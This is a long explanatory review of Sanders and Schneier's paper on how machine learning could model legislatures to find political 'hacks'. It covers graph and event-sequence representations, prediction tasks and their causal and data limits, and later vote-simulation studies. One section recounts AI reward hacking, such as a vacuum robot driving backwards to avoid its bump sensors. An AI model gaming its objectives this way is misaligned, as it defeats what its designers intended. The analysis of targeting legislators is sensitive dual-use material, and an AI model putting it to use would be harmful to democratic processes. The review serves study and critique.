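# Sanders and Schneier's "Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems"

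## What did the paper set out to do, and what does it mean by "AI hacking"?

Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, posted *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* on the preprint server arXiv on 8 October 2021 and revised it on 28 February 2023. The paper is about the data an artificial intelligence would need to find and exploit weaknesses in a political system, especially a legislature. It is a conceptual paper. Sanders and Schneier describe ways of representing lawmaking mathematically, list what a machine learning model (a program that learns patterns from examples) might predict from each representation, and speculate about how feasible and how dangerous the result would be. They did not assemble a dataset, train a model or run an experiment.

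Sanders has a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics and has worked as a science policy fellow in both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature, according to *Nathan Sanders*, his profile page at the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet-research centre where he was a fellow in 2020–2021. Schneier teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. The paper's thesis comes from Schneier's essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), which the Kennedy School's Belfer Center published that April. The essay also appears in the proceedings of CSCML 2021, a symposium on cyber security and machine learning, as Schneier's *Invited Talk* (2021).

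### What counts as a hack

Schneier uses "hacking" to mean more than breaking into computers. He defines a hack as a "clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of it, and also as anything a system permits that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Hacking in this sense differs from cheating because the hacker follows the rules, but to an end their makers never had in mind. Examples include card counting in blackjack, the filibuster and the curved hockey stick. Schneier admits that the definition is subjective, because somebody has to judge what a set of rules was for.

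Schneier's main example is the tax code, which he treats as computer code. It takes in a taxpayer's finances, runs a series of calculations, and produces an amount owed. Like any large program, it contains bugs. A drafting error in the US tax law of 2017 left the families of dead service members with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could profit from that mistake, so Schneier considers it a bug but not a vulnerability. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" is a vulnerability. Companies such as Google and Apple passed profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, and the combination of several countries' laws let them move the money to places that tax it lightly or not at all. Tax lawyers and accountants look for such vulnerabilities for a living, much as malicious security researchers search for them in software.

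Lobbyists sometimes get a loophole written into a bill on purpose, with or without the sponsoring legislator's knowledge. Schneier compares this to a programmer planting a back door, and says the lobbyist has hacked the process that makes tax law rather than the tax code itself. An AI that finds loopholes in statutes therefore does a rather different job from one that works out how to get a loophole enacted. Sanders and Schneier write mainly about the second kind, which has to model legislators as well as legal text.

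People have always hacked, but Schneier argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. High-frequency trading is ordinary stock trading at a pace that the designers of early markets never planned for. An automated service that contests parking tickets has helped to overturn hundreds of thousands of them in cities such as London and New York. Because finance, taxation and elections all now use software, a technique from one field can turn up in another. These examples illustrate the changes but don't measure them. Schneier also grants that people devised the strategies the trading systems use, so those systems are evidence about the speed of hacking but not about whether computers can discover hacks.

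Schneier worries that AI will automate the discovery of hacks too. Finding a new hack has always taken expertise, time, creativity and luck, and governments have been able to respond at a human pace. In late 2017, some taxpayers tried to get around a new cap on deductions by paying the next year's property tax early, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled on the practice before the year ended. Schneier doubts that any government could do this for hundreds or thousands of loopholes discovered at once.

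### Hacking on instruction and hacking by accident

Schneier describes two ways an AI could come to hack a system. Someone might tell it to, for example by feeding it the world's tax codes and asking for profitable loopholes. Or it might do so without anyone intending it, by pursuing the goal its designers wrote down rather than the one they meant, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, one programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back. Schneier's society-wide example is recommendation engines, which pushed extreme content because it kept people watching, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

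Schneier considers accidental hacking the more dangerous of the two because it can go unnoticed. The system appears to work, and its makers often cannot explain how it reaches its results. He still ranked them that way two years later, in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023).

The paper with Sanders nonetheless deals mostly with an AI that a person directs. Someone picks a political aim, trains a model on past cases and acts on its predictions. Sanders and Schneier think the most plausible near-term threat is "AI-assisted AI hacking", in which human attackers use immature AI systems for narrow tasks, such as rapidly analyzing leaked diplomatic cables or stolen text messages. They call these systems "just tools directed by people" in their 2023 Belfer Center article, *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI*. This focus makes the problem easier to think about,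 since a person supplies the goal, but it mostly leaves out the danger that Schneier had put first.

That article contains the authors' shortest definition of AI hacking. Hacks are strategies that follow a system's rules but subvert its intent, and AI hacking is the use of AI to discover, develop and carry out hacks against social, economic or political systems. The term does not refer to attacks on AI systems themselves. This definition drops two conditions from the 2021 essay, that the system's designers did not foresee the strategy and that someone loses by it. Schneier's 2023 book keeps the second condition, saying that a hack comes "at the expense of someone else affected by the system", as quoted in *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)*.

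The looser wording lets Schneier and Sanders count as AI hacking such tasks as identifying the members of Congress with the most influence over a bill and calculating the contribution that would sway a committee member's vote. They acknowledge that human lobbyists have long done some of the things on their list. Presumably someone who designed the American system of campaign finance anticipated that donors would try to influence committee votes, so on the strict definition these examples look more like faster lobbying than hacks. Schneier and Sanders answer that speed and reach give the machine an unfair advantage, since it could work in every state at once, while human lobbyists tend to concentrate on one. Whether that turns an ordinary tactic into a hack depends on what one takes the intent of a legislature to be, which is unclear from the definition.

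### Why Schneier expected legislatures to come late

Schneier says that before an AI can optimise within a system, let alone hack it, someone must give it a goal and the rules in a form that a computer can process, and it must get feedback on how well it is doing. The board game Go meets these requirements perfectly, because its rules are exact and every game ends in a win or a loss. Software comes fairly close. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which AI systems attacked one another's programs while patching their own. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against human teams at the same convention.

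Schneier expected AI to hack finance before other human institutions, because its rules already suit algorithms and a machine can score a goal like "maximum profit legally." Tax law combines formulas with language that lawyers argue over, so he expected tax lawyers to stay fully employed for some time. He thought AI would hack legislatures much later. He asks whether an AI could "independently discover gerrymandering." To find a new way of hacking a legislature, an AI would have to model how people behave, individually and in groups, and he thought this was a long way off.

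Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A computer can readily do the calculation if it is given the map, each neighbourhood's past votes and an instruction to maximise one party's seats, because these provide its rules, goal and feedback. Coming up with gerrymandering independently is harder. Somebody first had to notice that district boundaries could be moved for advantage, and a bare list of the rules for counting votes would not include that idea.

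Schneier argues that systems that run on flexible norms are more open to hacking than systems with rigid rules, because they leave more room for interpretation, but also that ambiguity protects a system from AI in the near term. Both claims can be true if a legislature, for example, is easy for a well-connected person to hack but hard for an AI. In that case, the protection lasts only until someone finds a good way to describe the legislature to the AI. Schneier was less guarded in *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021), a shorter piece for the Belfer Center's newsletter, where he listed legislative processes and elections alongside tax law as things one could train an AI on.

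Sanders and Schneier open their abstract by asking what the inputs would be to a machine whose output was the destabilization of a democracy. In effect, they take the case the essay had placed in the distant future and ask what would have to be true for it to work.

### Featurization, and the choice of legislatures

Machine learning models work on numbers, so a legislature has to be represented as numbers before a model can analyze it. Sanders and Schneier call this featurization, which they describe as "input specification and transformation". They use the term broadly, to cover deciding what to record about a real system, collecting it, and arranging it in a form a model can use.

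The paper illustrates featurization with images, text and molecules. A digital image needs little work, since it is already a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Text needs more, because one has to split it into words or parts of words and give each a number, or a list of numbers that reflects how people use it. A molecule has no natural left-to-right order, so a common choice is a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as the lines between them. The choice of representation limits what any model can learn. For example, no amount of training on atom counts would let a model separate ethanol from dimethyl ether, because the two contain the same atoms in different arrangements.

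Nothing in politics is as neatly structured as a molecule, but a legislature comes closer than most of it, including public opinion and diplomacy. A legislature keeps public records, and a fixed set of people vote, mostly yes or no.

These properties partly meet the conditions in Schneier's essay. The records describe the system, whether one arranges them as a network of political actors or as a sequence of political events, the two forms that Sanders and Schneier develop. The model predicts the recorded vote, and past votes show whether it predicted correctly. This feedback improves the model's forecasts. But a hack has to change something, and the feedback doesn't show an attacker whether acting on a forecast would have changed the vote.

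### The two versions

The first version covered more than legislatures. Its examples include using social media data to find effective channels for persuading voters, and predicting how US states enforce air pollution rules. In the revision, Sanders and Schneier narrowed the focus and wrote in the abstract that the models would predict the outcomes of "political, particularly legislative, systems". They also added a conclusion and a lot of newer research from political science, including studies of how to predict roll-call votes (votes in which a clerk records each member's choice) and of why members of Congress co-sponsor one another's bills.

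They also added large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released between the two versions. The revised paper still contains no experiment, but its new references include a test of such models as corporate lobbyists and a letter to *The New York Times* that ChatGPT wrote in reply to an essay by Sanders and Schneier. That same month, the two conceded that their idea had "seemed far fetched" in 2021.

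The paper also adds a defence of its own publication. An account of how to attack a legislature might help an attacker, but Sanders and Schneier justify theirs as "responsible disclosure" made directly to the public. In computer security, the phrase has a narrower meaning. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, an entry on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, defines it as telling the public about a flaw only after the responsible parties have had enough time to fix it.

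Sanders and Schneier have some excuse for publishing without a private warning, because a legislature has no manufacturer to warn. Schneier had already encountered this difficulty with the tax code, where it can be hard to say whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authorities should fix a flaw. In a democracy, the voters could fairly be called the responsible party. Perhaps a better defence is that the paper hardly counts as disclosure. It identifies no exploitable flaw in any particular legislature and supplies no working tool, so a private warning would have given nobody anything specific to fix.

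In the revised version, the authors thank an editor and anonymous reviewers, which implies that they had submitted the paper for publication. No journal version has turned up. On Schneier's website, the page *Papers in the Category "AI/LLMs"* has entries up to 2026 and gives the journal for many of them, including an article with Sanders in *Nature*. For this paper it gives only the preprint, with its original date of October 2021. This evidence is not conclusive, because an author's own list can fall out of date and nobody seems to have updated this entry after the revision, but it is reasonable to treat the paper as a preprint that some reviewers have read and commented on.

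## How can a legislature be turned into data that a model can learn from?

Sanders and Schneier propose two ways of turning a legislature into numbers. A graph records who has ties to whom, and a sequence records what people did and in what order.

### The legislature as a graph

In a graph of a legislature, a node usually stands for a person or an institution, such as a senator, a committee, a lobbyist or a constituent. An edge stands for a relationship between two nodes, such as a lobbyist's access to a senator. Nodes can also stand for bills, issues or budget lines. The edge between a senator and a bill might hold the senator's current position on the bill and past votes on the same issue.

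Nodes and edges both have features, which are facts about them written as numbers. A node's features could include the type of actor, seniority, budget or size of constituency. An edge's features could include the kind of relationship, how often the two sides communicate, and whether the relationship is current.

Sanders and Schneier treat political outcomes as a consequence of communication along the edges of a graph. This is a strong assumption, because the graph can account for a senator who votes from conviction only if someone has recorded that conviction as a feature of the senator's node.

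The paper writes a single graph as G_k = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. The subscript k picks out one graph from a collection of K, which might hold one graph for each US state legislature. With n nodes in a graph, three arrays hold the data:

| Symbol | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A, the adjacency tensor | n × n × p | p features of the edge between each pair of nodes |
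| X, the node feature matrix | n × m | m features of each node |
| Y, the graph labels | K × M | M outcomes for each of the K graphs, such as votes on M bills |

A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions. The adjacency tensor is a stack of p square grids, one for each edge feature, and row i, column j of each grid describes the edge from node i to node j. The grids do not have to be symmetric, since a lobbyist may call a senator who never calls back.

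Some of this notation comes from Gong and Cheng's *Exploiting Edge Features in Graph Neural Networks* (2018), which aimed to let models use more information about edges. One popular kind of graph model used only whether an edge existed, and another could use only a single number per edge. Gong and Cheng allowed a list of numbers for each edge, with all zeros meaning no edge. That convention works well for citation networks and molecules, but in politics a list of zeros could mean either that two people never speak or that nobody recorded their conversations.

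Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal (2024) built a tensor of this general kind for the US House of Representatives in *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passage*, using bills from January 2009 to January 2019. For each month and each pair of representatives, they counted the bills introduced that month that both had sponsored or cosponsored, and how many of those eventually passed the House. The third dimension is therefore time, and each month's grid is symmetric because they treated sponsors and cosponsors alike.

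They then gave older successes less weight, halving it every 6, 12 or 24 months, and gave each representative an influence score based on the share of jointly backed bills that passed. The score was a better indicator of whether a bill would pass than three standard measures of a person's position in a network. However, cosponsorship is an imperfect proxy for a working relationship. It takes a member little effort, and Sotoudeh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of cosponsors alone is a weak predictor of whether a bill will pass.

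### Four things to predict from a graph

A model trained on enough graphs with known outcomes could predict a property of a whole graph, which the paper calls graph label prediction. The property might be a molecule's toxicity in chemistry, or whether a legislature will pass a certain bill in politics. Someone promoting the bill could run the model on many legislatures and start with the most favourable one. They could also add an edge between two people in the graph and, if the predicted chance of passage goes up, try to bring those people together in real life.

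Link prediction is a method for finding edges that are missing from the data. If two legislators with little in common keep acting alike, they may be in contact, perhaps through someone else. An attacker who can't reach one of them could approach the other. But the legislators might also act alike because large employers in their districts have the same interests. Biologists use link prediction to guess which proteins interact, and they can check some of those guesses in a laboratory, but secret contact between two politicians is much harder to confirm.

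A model can also predict an unknown feature of a node, such as a legislator's unstated position on a bill. Muzio, O'Bray and Borgwardt (2020) explain how this usually works in *Biological network analysis with deep learning*, a review from which Sanders and Schneier take some of their notation. Training uses the entire network but measures the model's error only on nodes with known labels. The model learns from the legislators who have declared a position and predicts the positions of those who haven't. Sanders and Schneier imagine using the results to find the members who are easiest to persuade, or to guess who is about to run for office.

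The paper's fourth task is to explain a model's predictions. Examining a trained model might show that party matters far more to a vote than how often people talk, or that legislators from one region who agree on a secondary issue vote together on the main one. Such patterns are difficult to find in a large neural network. The paper suggests that a model simple enough to interpret directly may be better, but it also cites a method for extracting the part of a graph that a prediction depends on.

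That method is SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* to explain a trained model. It removes nodes from the graph step by step, using a tree search to decide which removals to explore, until only a small connected piece is left. It scores each piece by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Roughly, this is the average change in the model's prediction when the piece is added to various combinations of the other nodes. The highest-scoring piece becomes the explanation.

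Sanders and Schneier think this fourth task comes closest to Schneier's question of whether an AI could discover gerrymandering, because they regard a gerrymander as a recurring local pattern in a network that assigns constituents to districts. For example, one district might have a huge majority for the disadvantaged party, while each surrounding district has a modest majority for the other party. A model that had learned to predict seats from many maps might rely heavily on this pattern, and a method like SubgraphX could identify it.

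This is plausible, but SubgraphX explains one graph at a time, so somebody would still have to notice that the pattern recurred. More importantly, whoever built the data had already supplied much of the idea by recording the assignment of voters to districts as something that can vary.

### A toy example

The invented example below has five nodes: members A, B and C, a lobbyist L, and a constituent D. Each edge has two features: how often the two people talk and how long they have known each other. Each node has three features: position on a bill (+1 for, −1 against, 0 undecided), years in politics, and whether the person has a vote. The adjacency tensor therefore has 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 entries, and the node feature matrix has 5 × 3 = 15.

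Member C is undecided, with a score of 0, and has links to A, who supports the bill (+1), and B, who opposes it (−1). Suppose C's new score is half its old score plus half the average of its neighbours' scores. For simplicity, this rule ignores every feature except position. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. When z is four times C's new score, the function gives the chance that C votes yes.

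The neighbours average 0, so C's score stays at 0 and the chance of a yes vote is 0.50. Adding a link between C and the lobbyist, who supports the bill (+1), raises the neighbours' average to 1/3 and C's new score to 1/6. Multiplying that score by four gives about 0.67, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.66.

Graph neural networks work in much the same way, by passing information between neighbours. Averaging is a convenient way to combine this information because the result does not depend on the order the members are listed in. Each further round brings in information from one step further away, as Muzio and colleagues explain.

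Suppose the lobbyist has no link, and constituent D supports the bill (+1) and is linked only to B. In the first round, D's support raises B's score from −1 to −0.25, while A's score moves to 0.5. In the second round, these scores feed into C's score, and C's chance of voting yes rises to about 0.56, even though C and D have no direct link.

In a real model, training would set numbers like the half and the four by adjusting them until the predictions fitted past votes. The toy lobbyist makes a difference because the rule spreads positions along links. A trained model could show the same rise merely because lobbyists tend to talk to members who already agree with them.

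### The legislature as a sequence of events

A graph can include the age of a relationship as a feature, but it isn't a natural way to record the order of events, such as whether a lobbyist called before or after a hearing. The paper's other representation of a legislature is an ordered list of events x_0, x_1, …, x_T, each with an outcome y_t. An event's features could include who acted, what they did, where, and how popular they were at the time. The outcome could be the state of a bill after the event.

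The paper illustrates this with a simpler version where each event is a communication and x_t is a bit vector, a row of ones and zeros showing which actors took part. If the actors are a sponsor, a committee chair, a lobbyist and a party leader, in that order, 1010 means the sponsor and the lobbyist were in contact. The vector doesn't show who called whom or what they said, so a promise and a threat between the same actors are encoded identically.

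The model is a function f that maps the events to predicted outcomes:

ŷ_0, …, ŷ_T = f(x_0, …, x_T, A_t)

The hat on ŷ marks a prediction. A_t is an embedding, a set of numbers that summarises the events and that the model uses. It is unrelated to the adjacency tensor A, despite the shared letter. People fill in the adjacency tensor before training, whereas the model learns to produce the embedding.

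The notation follows Bai, Kolter and Koltun's *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018), although their f takes only the events as input. They compared recurrent networks with a simple convolutional network, a type better known from image analysis, on music, text and artificial memory tests. The convolutional network generally did better and retained information from further back in a sequence. That would be useful for modeling a bill that spends a year in committee, but none of their tasks involved politics.

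Bai and his co-authors also require that a prediction for time t use only events up to time t. They call this a causal constraint, which refers to the order of events, not to whether the model has learned what causes what. Sanders and Schneier note that many applications can do without it, such as language models that process a sentence in both directions. A forecaster needs it because later events won't be available when the forecast is made. For example, a model could use the governor's signature to predict very accurately that a bill passed committee, but there is no signature before the committee votes.

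The rule is easy to break without noticing. In the tensor that Sotoudeh and colleagues built, the entry for a given month includes bills introduced that month that passed later. This may be reasonable in a study of past influence, but a forecast made in that month would have to leave out those later successes.

### Three uses for a sequence

The simplest use is to predict an outcome. Sanders and Schneier's example is estimating how likely a sponsor is to withdraw a bill if a particular lobbyist contacts them before the first hearing. The user would add the hypothetical contact to the sequence and compare the predictions with and without it, much as the toy example added a link.

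A model can also generate the next event, x_{t+1}, add it to the sequence, and repeat. A user could try an opening move, look at the likely responses, and search for the series of events most likely to lead to the desired outcome. If the model gives probabilities, the user could spread the risk over several attempts at different times and in different jurisdictions.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of actors and steps. If each of four actors can be present or absent, there are 2^4 = 16 possible events at every step and 16^6 = 16,777,216 possible histories over six steps. With all 435 members of the House, a single step has 2^435 possibilities, a number with 131 digits. Past records can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, though most would never happen and a model does not have to examine them one by one. For a history outside those records,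 the model has to rely on its similarity to recorded ones in the ways that matter.

The last of the seven tasks is network inference, which uses a history of events to work out who influences whom. The paper cites *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Excitatory Point Process Networks* (Linderman and Adams, 2015), which uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes certain later events more likely for a while. If one legislator often cosponsors a bill shortly after another does, the model may infer a link from the earlier cosponsor to the later one. These links have directions and strengths, so the resulting network could supply the adjacency tensor for the graph methods. Since events in this model can only make other events more likely, it would not capture a legislator who backs away from a bill because a rival endorsed it.

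Researchers had inferred influence networks in Congress well before 2021, using votes rather than the timing of events. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012) estimates networks of all 100 US senators from voting records between 1989 and 2010. Influence appeared stronger between senators of the same party than across parties.

Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, developed a method for identifying key people in such a network. In their model, a senator votes yes if the influence of the yes voters, minus that of the no voters, exceeds the senator's personal threshold. An outcome is stable when no senator would want to switch, given how everyone else is voting. Irfan and Ortiz look for a set of senators, preferably a small one, whose votes would leave the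 desired result as the only stable outcome.

These people need not be the best connected. In a small example by Irfan and Ortiz, two people at the edge of the network are enough to settle the result, while a different group of three is not. Finding such a group is close to what the 2021 paper imagines an attacker doing. The approach shares a weakness with network inference generally, because senators who vote alike may simply agree rather than influence each other.

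### Are these tasks hacks?

Most of the seven tasks don't obviously lead to a hack, which has to follow the rules but subvert their intent. For example, party whips estimate how members will vote whenever the result looks close, and legislatures expect lobbyists to approach the members who seem persuadable.

Sanders and Schneier suggest that an attacker could use link prediction to expose an improper relationship, such as unlawful coordination between a candidate and an outside spending group, and then blackmail the people involved. But in *Hacking to harm and heal democracy*, a Harvard Ash Center interview about his 2023 book, Schneier says that hacks are "not against the rules". Blackmail and the coordination are both against the rules, so the blackmail would not be a hack even if AI made it easier.

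Some of the tasks could help with a known hack. Schneier counts hidden provisions in legislation as hacks, and one graph outcome the paper lists is whether a policy document will include a particular provision. A lobbyist could use a model that predicted this well to find where a hidden provision was most likely to survive.

Finding a new hack is harder. The most promising methods are searching for influential substructures, searching for a favourable arrangement of the network, and generating event sequences, because these can suggest actions nobody had in mind. In the same interview with the Ash Center, Schneier mentions "ox walking", a tactic in the Japanese legislature in which members walk so slowly to cast their votes that the vote never takes place. A sequence model could conceivably generate a tactic like this, but only if the data recorded how long members took to vote and was not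 just a bit vector of who spoke to whom.

Even with better data, a model trained on past events will tend to favour moves that resemble them, and a new hack by definition has no close precedent. The user could set it to search for unusual sequences, but its predictions are likely to be least reliable for those.

The model also has no direct way to check that a sequence is allowed. The paper's two representations describe actors and events, not the formalised rules that Schneier's 2021 Belfer Center essay called for, so the model has to infer the rules of procedure from the patterns they produce in the data. A rule that nobody has tested in living memory may leave no trace there, and such rules seem a likely place to find a hack. Sanders and Schneier briefly mention training an AI in a simulation of the political system. That would come closer to what Schneier's essay required, because someone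 would have to write the rules into the simulation.

Schneier's best reply is still that speed and scale can turn a permitted tactic into a subversive one. His essay for the Belfer Center describes researchers who used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments on a Medicaid issue. The administrators accepted them as the views of real people until the researchers admitted what they had done. Anyone may submit a comment, but a consultation is meant to find out what people think, and it can't do that if one person can pose as a thousand people.

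Lobbying may depend on similar limits. A legislature can tolerate lobbyists partly because each has limited time and their opponents can notice what they are doing and respond. Someone who used a model to run a coordinated campaign in every state at once, adjusting each approach as events unfolded, might follow every rule and still defeat the purpose of having the legislatures deliberate separately. On this view, the paper's portfolio of attacks could fairly be called a hack, while a lobbyist's use of the same model to choose which member to call first could not.

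## Could such a system work, and what has been shown since?

Sanders and Schneier name the need for data as the first obstacle to their proposal. Their models learn from labelled data, or past examples with known outcomes. For robust results, they write, a graph model typically needs hundreds of nodes to predict a fact about a node, thousands of edges to predict a missing edge, and thousands of whole graphs to predict an outcome for a graph. They knew of no dataset curated for these tasks in politics.

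One large legislature can meet the first two requirements. The US House has 435 members, and their cosponsorships provide many thousands of links. Whole graphs are much scarcer. If every US state legislature provided one graph per two-year session, collecting 1,000 would take 40 years, and the oldest graphs may not represent how those legislatures work now.

### The proposed remedies

Sanders and Schneier suggest building the data from public records, which in some places go back centuries, or from current legislatures, possibly supplemented by leaked messages. An engineer could link members who sit on the same committee, describe each member by party, district and past votes, and describe each link by how often the two cosponsor bills. This is feasible, but a committee list doesn't show whether members who had occasion to talk actually did. A model trained on it would have no confirmed examples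 of a back channel to learn from.

Language models have since made some of this work easier. In *LegiGPT*, Yun and Lee (2025) used GPT-4 to identify transport bills in South Korea's 21st National Assembly, then looked for the party, sponsor and regional factors associated with them. But *Political-LLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, still listed the shortage of specialised political datasets among the field's main problems.

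Another remedy is transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned from plentiful data to a case with little. Records of how dozens of states enforce air pollution rules might help predict enforcement in a state that has just adopted them. Congress's long record on gun control might help predict its actions on cybersecurity, where its record is shorter. The second transfer looks harder because the coalitions on the two issues may differ.

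The last remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a reward. It could train in a simulated legislature, much as an earlier AI learned to play the video game Breakout using the game's score. The model would not need thousands of historical examples, but somebody would have to build a simulator that responds as real legislators would.

Because of these difficulties, Sanders and Schneier saw AI-assisted people as the nearer threat. They also thought politics might be hard to hack however good the model, since generations of capable people have failed to achieve political outcomes reliably. That is a good reason to doubt that any system could dictate what a legislature does, but less reason to dismiss an attacker who makes many attempts and needs only a few to work. If a model raised the success rate of 100 bills from 4% to 6%, two more would become law.

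### Why thousands of bills are not thousands of examples

Counting each bill as an example is an obvious way around the shortage of graphs. About 10,000 bills are pending by the end of each two-year Congress, and about 4% of those introduced become law, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017), an article on computer scientist John Nay's bill-prediction system.

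However, these bills pass through almost the same network, with the same leaders, committee chairs and party majorities. A model can learn from differences between the bills, such as subject and sponsor, but it needs data from other Congresses or legislatures to learn whether different relationships would have produced different laws.

A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost when outcomes are correlated. If n examples come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the examples carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 10,000 bills from one Congress are equivalent to about 20 independent examples. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so it understates what a model could learn about differences between bills, but it is a good reason for caution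 about claims concerning the network.

Bills also repeat one another. Nay told the Centre for Public Impact that he was surprised to keep seeing the same content in Congress after Congress. If a researcher randomly splits bills into training and test sets, near-copies can end up in both, and the model will seem to predict better than it does. Training on earlier bills and testing on later ones is stricter and closer to what an attacker would need.

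### What would adding a link cause?

Sanders and Schneier suggest testing a new link in the graph and then introducing the two people it connects in real life, which treats a prediction as if it were a causal effect.

Suppose 60 members of a chamber favour a bill and 40 oppose it. A lobbyist meets 50 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents but changes nobody's mind. With or without a meeting, 90% of supporters and 10% of opponents vote yes. That means 46 of the 60 members who met the lobbyist vote yes (77%), compared with 12 of the 40 who didn't (30%). A model trained only on meetings and votes would associate a meeting with a 47 percentage point increase in the chance of a yes vote, even though the meetings had no effect.

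Recording each member's earlier position would solve the problem in this example. But in practice, lobbyists choose whom to meet partly using information that no dataset contains, such as a private hint that a member is wavering.

An experiment would avoid this problem. The lobbyist would list the undecided members, randomly choose which ones to meet, and compare how the two groups voted. The experiment would have to be large, because even with 200 members in each group and votes about evenly split, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so the lobbyist could easily miss an effect smaller than 10 points. Few bills have 400 undecided members, so the lobbyist would have to repeat the experiment across bills or states. Members also talk to each other, so a meeting with one can sway another in the group that the lobbyist didn't meet. Randomly choosing whole legislatures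 instead would mostly prevent this, but would leave far fewer units to compare.

A researcher who can't run an experiment could look for links that arise by chance. If a chamber assigns offices by lottery, for example, members become neighbours regardless of their views. The researcher could also compare how votes change among members whose regular lobbyist retires and among similar members whose lobbyist stays. This comparison works only if the two groups' votes would have changed in the same way had no lobbyist retired.

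An attacker working in many states at once could run such experiments, much as advertisers test two versions of an advertisement. The attacker would then learn which actions cause which outcomes, information that historical records lack. This makes the scale of an attack more worrying than the speed of any single prediction.

### Predicting lobbying and votes

Some useful labelled data existed before the 2021 paper. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, matched US lobbying disclosures to the text of 103,243 bills, roughly half of them lobbied. Using the text alone, their models predicted with 78% accuracy whether a bill had any reported lobbying. Accuracy rose to about 88% when the lobbied group contained only bills lobbied at least 50 times.

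They reasoned that lobbying leaves traces in a bill's wording, and hoped their method would help enforce disclosure law by finding unreported lobbying. But the subject of a bill may explain much of the result. Their sample has 3,934 unlobbied commemorative bills and only 414 lobbied ones, while lobbied health bills outnumber unlobbied ones by about two to one. A model could do fairly well by learning that health bills are lobbied more often than commemorative ones.

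Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PAR*, built a graph closer to the one Sanders and Schneier describe. It connected 1,069 entities, including legislators, states, parties and offices, with 9,248 edges, and they trained a graph neural network on it. They also used ratings of legislators by the AFL-CIO, a union federation, and Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group. The system predicted roll-call votes with 90.3% accuracy on a random split and 89.9% on a split by time. Always guessing the more common vote was right about 77% of the time.

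This shows that a political graph of the required size is practical to build and good for forecasting. It is much weaker evidence about the value of knowing who talks to whom, since the edges record public facts such as party and home state. The best earlier model was also only 0.1 to 0.2 points behind. The stricter split did matter for some of the simpler systems that Feng and colleagues compared, such as one based on bill text, which fell from 87.3% to 82.0%.

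Language models changed the method because they can imitate a legislator without being trained on thousands of that legislator's votes. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) simulated 432 members of the US House. They gave a model each member's biography, district, sponsorship record and 20 past votes, and had the simulated leaders vote first so that the others could consider those votes. With GPT-4o-mini, the system did better than five earlier methods. However, the biographies came from the March 2024 versions of Wikipedia pages, which were probably later than many of the votes, so a real forecaster might not have had some of the information.

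In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) built simulated members from a database of more than three million posts on X. For each of 13 bills, they had every simulated member write posts answering 20 questions about it, then used the similarities between members' answers to predict their votes. The median accuracy was 0.87, against 0.62 when they used the members' most relevant real posts instead. On some bills, assuming that every member would vote with their party was more accurate than the simulation.

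The test was also easier than forecasting a bill's fate, because the classifier predicted the votes of one group of members after learning how the rest had voted on the same bill. This is like filling gaps in a nearly complete count. Such a method could help a lobbyist in the last days before a vote, but not one who is still deciding whether to introduce the bill.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) is the most informative test for an attacker. It asked language models to vote as each of 710 members, given the member's details and anonymised speeches from the debate, but no past votes. The data contain 27,770 individual decisions but only 47 proposals, so the decisions are again not independent. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed votes against false predictions.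 Always predicting a yes vote scored 0.666.

Kreutner and colleagues then replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side. In the configuration they tested, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. National party was the strongest predictor, so the model could do well while making little use of the arguments. A model that gives nearly the same answer whichever argument it receives can't show which argument would change a member's vote, though real members may ignore the debate too.

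### Lobbying letters and simulated voters

Predicting a vote is only part of lobbying. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a model could identify which bills were relevant to a particular company. On 485 pairs of bills and companies, OpenAI's then-newest GPT-3.5 model was right 75.1% of the time. Always answering "not relevant" scored 70.9%, about 20 fewer correct pairs. The previous model scored only 52.2%, and Nay took the improvement as a sign that later models would do better.

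The same model drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company endorsed government negotiation of drug prices, which the company would probably have opposed. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them, and the next letter was much more like a lobbyist's. He did not test whether the letters could persuade a legislator.

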